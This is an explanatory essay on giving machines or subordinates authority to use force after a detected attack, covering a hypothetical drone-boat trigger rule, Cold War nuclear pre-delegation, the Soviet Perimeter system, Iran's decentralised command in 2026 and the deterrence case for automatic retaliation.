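# Risks of letting AI act on its own once an attack is detected

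## What it means to give a machine authority only after an attack

Conditional authority is permission to use force that takes effect only once a stated condition is met, usually that an attack has happened. It may be given to a person, such as an officer with standing orders to follow if contact with the capital is lost, or to a machine, such as a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles without a command from the crew. States have made both kinds of arrangement since the Cold War because they feared that an attack would come too fast for anyone to respond, or would kill the people authorized to order a response. Advances in AI have widened the range of conditions that a machine could plausibly check, reviving an old argument about whether such arrangements make anyone safer.

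### Six boats in a strait

In a hypothetical case, a navy sends six armed, uncrewed boats to patrol a strait. A commander controls them by radio from a frigate over the horizon, and normally they fire only on the commander's order. But the navy's planners expect an enemy to jam the radio before attacking, which would leave the boats unable to shoot back. So the planners add a rule that the boats may return fire if someone has fired on them and the radio link has been dead for ninety seconds.

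Any rule of this type has five parts, and the planners have so far settled about one and a half of them.

1. Someone has to arm it. Arming is the earlier human step that switches the rule on. The commander might arm it for one dangerous night, or a headquarters ashore might leave it armed for months.
2. The machine has to measure a condition. The boats carry microphones, radar, shock sensors in the hull and a clock that restarts with every radio message. The trigger is the pattern of readings that the designers chose to count as "under fire and out of contact".
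3. The rule grants some particular authority. "Return fire" could mean a machine gun or an anti-ship missile.
4. That authority has a reach. It might cover only the vessel that fired, or every vessel of the same navy, within two kilometres or across the whole strait.
5. It has to end. The radio might come back, a timer might run out, or the boats might simply run out of ammunition.

Ending this kind of authority is hard, even with human commanders. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a comparison of advance authority for nuclear and cyber weapons, Feaver and Geers argue that authority ought to return to civilian leaders as soon as reliable communication does, but that this would be difficult to bring about in a fast-moving crisis. The problem is worse for the boats. Under their rule's loss-of-contact condition, they have authority only when nobody can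 reach the commander, so nobody can send a recall while they have it. Any limit that is to work during that time has to be on board before the boats leave port.

The loss-of-contact condition is not quite an independent check on the evidence of gunfire. Suppose a fuel leak causes an explosion on the boat that relays the group's radio. The shock sensors register a hit, and the blast wrecks the aerial. Ninety seconds later, both conditions for the trigger are met, though nobody has attacked anything. The explosion is a common cause, meaning one fault or event that sets off several supposedly independent sensors.

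### Evidence of an attack

The instruments on the boats detect a bang, a fast-moving radar echo or a jolt through the hull. An attack is something another party does on purpose, and no instrument on board can measure that intent. Satellites that watch for nuclear missiles have the same limit, since they detect the heat of a rocket rather than a foreign government's decision to attack. However good the equipment, a trigger is only evidence of an attack, and inferring an attack from it can go wrong in three different ways.

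A trigger is misread when an accident, a fault or an innocent event sets it off. Examples include the fuel leak and a practice shell that lands short during another navy's exercise.

Someone can spoof the trigger by forging evidence of an attack or the attacker's identity. An adversary could feed the boats' radar false echoes of incoming shells. Or a ship could fire on the boats while broadcasting a neighbour's identification signal, so that the boats shoot at the neighbour.

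A manufactured trigger is a real event that someone staged or provoked to set off the rule. A militia that wants two navies at war could jam the radio and send a speedboat to fire a few live rounds into the nearest hull. A government that wants a pretext could steer its own boats towards a nervous coastguard and tell the frigate to stop transmitting.

These cases overlap, since a militia that shoots under another country's flag has both manufactured the event and spoofed the culprit. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. Better sensors would help with the practice shell but not with the militia, whose gunfire was real and correctly detected. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, defines failure broadly to include coding errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys, but the definition depends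 on a system's inability to perform as intended. Boats that return the militia's fire have performed exactly as intended, so the definition fits a manufactured trigger badly.

### Before or after the blow

The planners could have based their rule on an earlier sign. Warships can often detect another vessel's targeting radar locking on to them, which may come just before a missile. A rule based on that signal would have a warning trigger, which responds to signs that an attack is coming, while a rule based on hull damage would have an impact trigger, which responds to signs that an attack has landed. For nuclear weapons, a warning trigger would respond to a radar track of approaching missiles, and an impact trigger to the detection of a nuclear explosion.

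Acting on a warning lets a force respond before it loses its weapons, but the evidence is weaker because a radar lock can be a threat, a drill or a bluff. An impact is much harder to mistake for something else, though even a real explosion does not identify who caused it. If a force waits for an impact, the systems it needs to respond must also survive the attack.

Launch on warning relies on the same early evidence but leaves a person to decide whether to fire nuclear missiles before the enemy's missiles land. The United States can respond while under attack, before it loses the bulk of its nuclear forces, according to *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) by Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thinks the arrangement fraught. Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible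 launches, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that the time for checking the warning and choosing a response has traditionally been about 15 to 30 minutes. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut it to under 10 minutes.

That is a dreadful way to make a decision, but a person still makes it after seeing the evidence. Automatic retaliation is a counter-attack that follows from a trigger without a new human decision, so the last human choice comes before there is any evidence. The timing of that last choice is the clearest way to distinguish between similar arrangements.

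| Arrangement | Last human decision | What happens when the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | After the warning, before impact | A leader decides within minutes whether to fire |
| Pre-delegation | During the emergency | A subordinate judges whether the leader's conditions hold, and whether to fire |
| Conditional authority for a machine | At arming, before any attack | The machine fires if its trigger is met |
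| Full autonomy without a condition | At activation | The machine selects targets and fires; no attack need have happened |

In pre-delegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use weapons in specified emergencies. This authority is also conditional, but it goes to a person instead of a machine. Feaver and Geers recount that General Thomas Power, head of the US Strategic Air Command, told Congress that he held "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Unlike a machine, an officer whose instruments indicate an attack can doubt them, telephone someone, ask why anybody would attack today, and decline to fire.

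The same freedom is dangerous because, as Feaver and Geers point out, a commander who can act with all communications down must hold everything needed for a valid order, and so could make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain. A machine has no motive to do this, but anyone who can alter its software gains much the same power. Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, combined automation with delegation to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official.

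Full autonomy instead concerns who picks the target. The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that hunts for tanks on its own fits that definition, even if it doesn't wait for an attack. The six boats also fit it, with the added condition that an attack must come first.

### In, on and out of the loop

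Debates about such weapons usually describe human control in terms of a "loop", the steps from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. The Department of Defense's directive uses different terms for roughly the same categories: semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without that supervision.

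People inside the military misunderstand its policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 a US colonel working on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point, but the policy contained no such requirement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this confusion.

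The boats show why one label per weapon is not enough. Their commander is in the loop while the radio works and out of the loop when it fails. Nobody is ever on the loop, because supervising the boats after the radio fails would require that same radio link.

A person's presence also doesn't settle much by itself, because a commander who approves whatever appears on the screen has in effect left the decision to the trigger. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, warns that this bias is strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions that fit the minutes after a reported attack. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the near-universal agreement that a human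 should stay in the loop on nuclear use.

### Two ways to be wrong

The boats can fire when nobody has attacked them, or fail to fire when somebody has. Tightening the rule makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. If the planners require two boats to register hits instead of one, the fuel leak no longer starts a battle, but an enemy can sink a single boat without drawing return fire. Unlike a change in the threshold, better sensors can reduce both errors at once.

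How sure the machine ought to be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an attack really happened, given that the trigger is met. Let *W* be the harm of firing wrongly and *L* the loss from staying silent after a real attack. Firing does less expected harm than silence when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If shelling a passenger ferry by mistake would be nine times as bad as losing the patrol, the boats should fire only when the evidence makes an attack more than 90% likely. The boats carry no crew, so *L*, the harm from failing to respond to a real attack, is fairly small, which argues for a demanding trigger. For nuclear retaliation, *L* is hard even to define, because firing back may protect nobody once the missiles have landed. The case for retaliating rests mostly on the threat's value in deterring an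 attack beforehand.

Nuclear planners call the tension between the errors the always/never dilemma. Weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it, and never launch otherwise. Feaver and Geers write that the weapons must be available even after a surprise attack, but must never be used by accident or without authorisation. Many measures that serve one demand put the other at risk. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control far tighter than for ordinary weapons, which can conflict with both. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis favour "always" too heavily, because the steps that keep a force constantly ready work against the barriers to unwanted use.

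Conditional authority can lead to a mistaken attack without breaking the requirement that weapons never be used without authorisation. If the boats shell the ferry after a misread trigger, they are still acting with authorisation, because the commander armed the rule, the readings met its conditions, and the rule allowed the boats to fire. A check that only confirms whether an order is genuine would pass the whole sequence. Codes and keys cannot catch the mistake, which is that the readings met the trigger but did not reflect what had happened.

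Not every such design is reckless. The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and it explicitly rejects minimizing that risk by never engaging. That is plainly right for a ship facing a salvo of missiles. Feaver and Geers likewise find the case for advance nuclear authority much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles of the Cold War. Those missiles had only a short time to work, and they would have exploded mainly over American and Canadian airspace, which would have put less pressure on the enemy to escalate.

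### Where things stand

No nuclear-armed state has publicly given launch authority to an AI system. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them even intended to build AI directly into nuclear command. But by September 2026, according to *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI was being integrated into nuclear systems before safeguards were under way. Integration can mean that AI helps sort and check warning data, without any authority to launch.

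The formal limits on giving AI this authority are weak. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must not replace human judgement in nuclear launches, but the agreement is not binding. France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep human control over every action critical to nuclear use, but, as Shanahan notes, the text does not mention AI. US law is firmer, as the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions.

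The commentary in AI Frontiers relies more on politics, arguing that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz also think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. The argument is persuasive about an AI that decides while the president is alive and reachable, but it is weaker against conditional authority, where a leader gives up no control until they are unable to decide.

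Machines that fire in response to a trigger are common among conventional weapons. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, observes that the Aegis combat system on US warships and the Patriot air-defence system have modes with varying levels of autonomy. US policy normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided the weapons target equipment, not people. In 2023 it extended the waiver to weapons defending uncrewed vessels. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, noticed that this extension is not limited to fast or massed attacks.

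On a plain reading, the six boats narrowly fail to qualify for that waiver. A supervised weapon is one whose operator can intervene, but the boats' rule takes effect only when the operator can't. They would therefore need the senior review, as well as limits on time and area, which the policy requires. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense also required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets by themselves when communications were lost. The 2023 text has no such requirement, and it doesn't cover autonomous cyber operations, where the pressure to respond at machine speed is at least as great.

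These rules may not last. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. As of early December, no replacement appears to be public.

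## Advance authority in the Cold War: Eisenhower's instructions and the Soviet Perimeter system

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a rule much like the one for the six boats, but it covered American nuclear weapons and gave authority to generals and admirals. The armed forces could use the weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a specific decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place. Eisenhower wrote parts of the directive himself, as Feaver and Geers recount.

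The fear behind advance authority was decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order a reply. That fear was reasonable and outlasted Eisenhower. High-altitude nuclear explosions could paralyse communications and cut warning of an attack to as little as seven minutes, according to the military history described in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that a president caught in Washington could either command the forces until he died or try to escape, but not both.

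### What Eisenhower allowed

Eisenhower started with air defence, authorising nuclear weapons in April 1956 against air attack over the United States, its territories and its coastal air defence zones, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, an internal analysis for the White House. The 1957 authorisation also covered attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States.

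Officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions commanders could follow. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's approval of the instructions to late 1959. They went to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. According to Feaver and Geers, as many as seven commanders held launch authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

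Much of the delay was over wording. In June 1958 Eisenhower objected that giving the authority to a "local commander" would be going rather far, though he conceded that a fast enough attack might require it. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody. A draft from that summer would have allowed unrestricted attacks on any part of the communist forces. By December Eisenhower's adviser Gordon Gray was calling that language too broad, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

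The finished instructions covered four kinds of attack, which Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, sets out:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States;
- missiles, bombers or strafing aircraft hitting a major US force;
- a major assault on an area abroad that major US forces occupied;
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

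The list kept a border skirmish from setting off a nuclear war, but it mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have replied with nuclear weapons. Burr points out that this suited Eisenhower's idea of deterrence, and that NATO plans at the time assumed early nuclear use anyway.

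The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor again. It had no other time limit, and nobody had to activate it for a particular crisis. Eisenhower approved the instructions in 1959, and they remained in effect through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises because President John F. Kennedy let them stand.

### How a commander was to know

Eisenhower insisted that a commander must actually know that a nuclear attack had hit the continental United States. The instructions to Strategic Air Command, which the State Department has published with many redactions, reflect this requirement. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, each commander had to ensure he did not take on the authority "through accident or misinformation". Retaliation would normally wait for the president's order. The drafters assumed the president would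 know about as much as the Pentagon did about the attack and who had launched it.

The exception applied when the president and the responsible Pentagon officials could no longer communicate. The instructions then required that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, could not be contacted. Any retaliation also had to be against the enemy identified as responsible. These rules are fairly demanding on paper, though the confirmation procedures are still secret.

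In the version for the Atlantic Command, the commander had to work out beforehand every possible way of getting through, and try them in an emergency. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred. So in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, silence is itself the evidence of an attack, and no longer a second condition alongside it. The section on retaliation refers back to an earlier procedure for confirming a nuclear attack, which may well be this same test of communications, though redactions make it hard to be certain.

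Burr thinks later documents may have superseded these papers, because every page has a line drawn through it. But the papers still show how easily a rule with two conditions can turn into a rule with one. A commander who has tried every cable, radio and relay knows more than one whose telephone has gone dead, but he has learned only that the network is down.

The Atlantic instructions included one protection against a mistake. The commander had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, whereas a ballistic missile could not be recalled after launch.

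### Air defence and retaliation

Commanders had much more freedom to destroy approaching bombers than to bomb the Soviet Union. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised the arrangements in a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published. They came to roughly this:

| What was under attack | What a commander could do without the president |
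|---|---|
| US territory, from approaching bombers or from submarines about to fire | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting anyone |
| US forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, if he could not reach the president or had to act to avert a catastrophic defeat; not attack Soviet territory |
| The continental United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory, if he headed Strategic Air Command and could not reach the president |

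Eisenhower had called advance authority against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter", and the first row reflects that view. The authority still covered a great many weapons. US war plans called for thousands for air defence, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

The second row was supposed to stop a fight over Berlin from automatically becoming a war between the two homelands. It is doubtful how well this would have worked, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept nuclear explosions among its troops without retaliating against American cities, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

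The duty to consult also had a loophole. A commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president, but only so far as this was consistent with preserving his command. An officer who believed that missiles were about to destroy his bombers on the ground could reasonably read that as permission to stop trying.

In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and decided that only the president should order a response. But in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions. The National Security Archive's records do not make clear what, if anything, had changed his mind.

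### Furtherance

Johnson understood the 1964 instructions, code-named Furtherance, to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. If the president and his successors could not be reached during a surprise attack, commanders could attack the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, whichever member had struck first. General Andrew Goodpaster, a senior officer at the Pentagon, clarified that the bloc meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

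By this time the Soviet Union and China had fallen out, and American planners knew it. The main US nuclear war plan let the president hold back strikes on China, or on some of the smaller communist states. Furtherance gave no such option to an officer acting for a dead president. The response was therefore least selective when nobody above the officer could correct a mistake.

On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings about Vietnam, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford asked Johnson to change this. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* record three recommendations. The first would let commanders respond against the Soviet Union or China instead of automatically attacking both, and make a limited response to a small or accidental attack. The second would have them answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The third would give them two documents instead of one.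 Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day.

It is hard to establish what would have triggered the old plan. In the National Security Archive's 2018 account, someone had to confirm nuclear explosions on US territory. But Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, writes that a conventional or accidental attack would have been enough. Clifford told Johnson that the existing plan required a nuclear response to a conventional attack, which supports the second reading, although Burr is unsure which plan Clifford meant. If even the president's advisers had only just noticed a problem this large, it seems unlikely that commanders in the field all understood their orders the same way.

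In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements. Research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, indicates that pre-delegation continued at least into the late 1980s. Both could be true if the revocation was partial or never happened. It is not publicly known whether any US commander holds such authority today.

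### Admiral Felt's bad telephone line

The example of pre-delegation that is hardest to defend comes from the Pacific. In 1959 and 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He joined a study of nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific from Hawaii. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls learning that Felt could launch nuclear operations if he lost contact with Washington in a crisis, and that Felt had given his subordinates the same authority on similar terms.

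Ellsberg reports that the link between Washington and Hawaii went down about once a day on average, as did the link between Hawaii and the western Pacific. The loss-of-contact condition was therefore met routinely without any attack, so nearly all the protection had to come from the other condition, a commander's judgement that there was a crisis or an attack.

Ellsberg visited Kunsan, a small air base in South Korea, to see how an officer there might make such a judgement. Papers Past's *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’* reports that he later told a news conference about a major at the base who in 1960 had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major believed he could launch the planes on his own authority if he thought they were in danger. They would fly to a rendezvous point and circle, and were supposed to return if no order to attack arrived.

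That procedure treats silence as an instruction to return, but a bomb on the pilots' base would also produce silence. Ellsberg asked the officer what pilots who knew this would do if they heard nothing on their first real alarm. The officer thought most of them would come back, but added that if one went ahead they might as well all go, since the war would be on. Ellsberg also told Davies (2017), in the interview *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War*, that there was no message for stopping an attack once crews had received a valid order to go. That fits poorly with the Atlantic Command's instruction about recalling bombers. Perhaps practice in the Pacific differed from the written instructions in the Atlantic, or perhaps the planners had provided for a warning about recall but not for a way to recall the bombers.

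The evidence for Felt's delegation is Ellsberg's own testimony, which calls for some care because in December 1958 Eisenhower had specifically opposed letting commanders pass the authority down without presidential approval. Either Felt had an approval that is still secret, or he exceeded his instructions, or Ellsberg misunderstood something. But Ellsberg was telling the Kunsan story publicly by 1977, before the relevant documents became public, and those documents later confirmed his larger claim that Eisenhower had delegated authority at all. Ellsberg also says he briefed Bundy about the Pacific in January 1961, the same month Bundy sent Kennedy his warning about subordinate commanders.

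### For and against

Ellsberg was appalled by much of what he found, but he thinks some delegation is nearly essential. Without it, a single bomb on Washington could prevent the United States from retaliating, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to bomb the city.

Feaver and Geers develop the case by comparing pre-delegation with its alternatives. The constitutional line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. It is slow, most of the people on it know little about nuclear war plans, and many of them work in the same city. A second option is to let command pass automatically from the president to the defence secretary and then down through the officers. This has a weak legal basis and could produce several acting presidents at once if communication links came back and failed again. Building communications that could survive anything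 would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all.

Pre-delegation avoids much of this and costs almost nothing. The president stays legally in charge, and his standing instructions replace the order he would presumably have given. He can make them as strict or loose as he likes.

The argument is strongest on law and cost and much weaker on control, as Feaver and Geers recognise when they discuss the case against it. Many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps them from arming without a code. A commander who must be able to act when nobody is left to send the code has to hold it already. No lock can then enforce the president's conditions, however strict they are. The commander could issue an unauthorised order that looks genuine, and the crew that turns the keys could not tell whether the conditions had been met.

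The safeguard is therefore the commander's integrity and temperament. General Curtis LeMay, an early head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. No one doubted his loyalty, but he had decided for himself that signs of a coming attack were enough to justify a strike.

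The instructions are also hard to write, because specific ones will probably not fit the emergency that actually happens, and loose ones leave a great deal to whoever holds them. Publicity is a similar problem. A secret arrangement cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, but publishing it lets the enemy learn what to defeat. American presidents chose secrecy. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, spoke publicly about delegation, Johnson denied that it existed and never corrected the denial. Britain found a neater compromise in its letters of last resort, which each prime minister writes by hand to tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear war has destroyed the government. The public knows that the letters exist, but their contents stay in a safe on board.

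### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union built a more mechanical system, Perimeter, meant to ensure that its surviving missiles would still receive a launch order. By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles launched from submarines or West Germany could reach Moscow within minutes. In a test in November 1984, a rocket in flight transmitted the command that launched an intercontinental missile. The system entered service in 1985.

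Three accounts supply most of what outsiders know about it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, described it in *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), and Nicholas Thompson, in an article for *Wired* titled *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), both drew on interviews with him. Put together, they give this sequence:

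1. In a crisis, the leadership arms the system. In peacetime it lies mostly dormant.
2. A network of sensors looks for the physical effects of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shaking ground, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the top military command. In Thompson's version, if the links are working and nothing more happens for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it stands down, because somebody who can give orders is presumably alive.
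4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a small crew of duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and as they fly across the country they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

In some ways this is a more careful design than Eisenhower's. Someone has to arm it for a particular crisis. Losing contact does not trigger it by itself, so a day like one of Felt's would not have mattered. Because it requires an impact, a false radar track of approaching missiles could not set it off.

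As with the boats' rule, however, a single event could satisfy both main conditions. If the leaders had already armed the system, one weapon going off by accident near the General Staff's communication links could be enough. Nothing in the sequence establishes who caused the explosion, whereas the American instructions at least required an identified enemy. Perimeter's designers apparently took the answer for granted, which was not unreasonable in 1985.

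### How automatic was it?

Perimeter's nickname, Dead Hand, suggests a machine that would destroy the United States after everyone in Moscow had died. Short descriptions of the system often leave out the duty officers. Feaver and Geers, for instance, describe Perimeter in a note as a system that provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a strike.

According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, in which computers would have launched the retaliation with no human decision, but the leadership decided against it. The system they built kept the crew in the bunker as a last human barrier. In a 1994 newspaper article, written after Blair had revealed the system to American readers, Yarynich presented the crew and the preconditions as safeguards. He also argued that Perimeter calmed leaders who might otherwise have fired on a doubtful warning. Thompson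 puts more emphasis on guaranteed retaliation and calls the system automatic, but his account also includes the officers.

All three keep a person at the end of the sequence, but they differ over how much that person matters. Yarynich told Hoffman that he could imagine an officer in the bunker refusing because half the world was already gone and destroying the other half would be pointless. Thompson says the person on duty might be a minister sent down during the crisis or a junior officer just out of the academy. By then the crew would have learned from the system that the country was under nuclear attack and that their superiors were silent, with no obvious way to check either. If they had trained for years to launch in exactly those conditions, their decision would involve little independent judgment.

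Other testimony conflicts more directly. John Hines interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s for a study commissioned by the Pentagon. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, described a system that sensors could trigger even if the whole leadership was dead. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, said the military had rejected the fully automatic version. Some of the disagreement may come from people using one nickname for two designs. The more detailed accounts support the version with a crew, but they are not three independent confirmations, because they rely heavily on Yarynich, who was proud of the system.

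Perimeter may well still be in use. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that it was. How much Russia has changed it since 1985 is unknown.

### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. From 1967 to 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System consisted of Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. After launch, they would have broadcast a recorded message to bombers, submarines and missile crews across a large part of the world.

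A person had to supply that message, and a crew had to launch the rocket on a valid order. The rockets could deliver an order when the ground stations were gone, but the question of who could give one remained open. The United States also had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. As Thompson notes, it never connected them to the rockets in a system like Perimeter.

In practice, the American and Soviet systems were more alike than the phrase "doomsday machine" suggests. An American general with pre-delegated authority could in principle have given the launch order, and a command rocket could have transmitted it. In both countries, the last decision might have fallen to an officer cut off from the government. The American officer, a senior commander, had to find out for himself what had happened and had considerable freedom in deciding how to respond, while the Soviet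 crew received a conclusion already produced by a machine.

### Iran in 2026

Advance authority has since had something close to a wartime test, with conventional weapons. The American and Israeli air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls most of the country's missiles. The Guards had prepared for such losses. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that since about 2009 each of Iran's 31 provinces has had its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, which can go on fighting if it loses contact with Tehran. Senior sources told Hafezi and McDowall, in the Reuters report *La Guardia Revolucionaria de Irán toma el mando* of 4 March, that the Guards had also delegated authority well down the ranks before the attack.

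On 1 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States, "was not our choice." He said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

Iran kept up heavy missile and drone fire after losing its leaders, as supporters of pre-delegation would predict, but the evidence is ambiguous. One analyst who spoke to RFE/RL took the barrages as a sign that the command system was still functioning. If so, the advance instructions may have mattered less than Araghchi implied. Araghchi also had an obvious motive for saying that nobody in Tehran had chosen to hit Oman. The Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) suggested that his remarks might be an excuse, meant partly to soothe angry neighbours.

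The dangers look much like the ones that worried Eisenhower. Fire also hit Qatar, another mediator. On 4 March Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian missile near its border, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones at an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. If local units were responsible, their general instructions had led them to widen the war to countries that Iran had good reason to leave alone. If they were not, the neighbours still had to decide how to respond without knowing whether anyone in Tehran had ordered the attacks.

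In late October, Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, told commanders to respond immediately to "any kind and level of threat," without geographical limits, according to Silverman (2026) in *Khamenei orders Iran military response "without geographical limitations"*. He does not seem to have concluded that the conditions for using force should be narrower. His order sets a lower threshold than Eisenhower's instructions, which required a major attack.

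## The argument that an automatic reply prevents attacks

Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter and Iran's provincial commands had a common purpose. If killing the leaders will not stop the reply, an enemy has less reason to kill them. The case for automatic retaliation goes a step further and takes the decision away from subordinates too. It has five premises:

1. Deterrence works only if the enemy expects a reply that would cost more than the attack would gain.
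2. The reply is in doubt, because an attack might kill the leaders or cut them off, or because leaders who survived might see no point in retaliating.
3. A machine that retaliates without a new human decision removes that doubt.
4. The enemy knows about the machine and believes that it works.
5. The attacks the machine prevents outweigh the harm it does by firing when nobody has attacked.

The argument depends on all five. A person can consistently believe that such a machine would deter attacks very well and that nobody should build one.

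### How much doubt an attacker will tolerate

Let *G* be what the enemy gains by attacking instead of holding back, *C* the cost of the reply to the enemy, and *q* the chance that the reply comes. Attacking pays if *G* is greater than *q* × *C*, so the threat of a reply deters when

*q* > *G* / *C*.

With nuclear weapons *C* is enormous, so *q* can be small. If losing its cities would be a hundred times as bad for the enemy as a successful attack would be good, any chance of a reply above 1% is enough to deter it. Raising the chance from 60% to 99% would then add no deterrence. This is a serious problem for the whole argument, because an enemy can seriously doubt that a reply will come and still be deterred.

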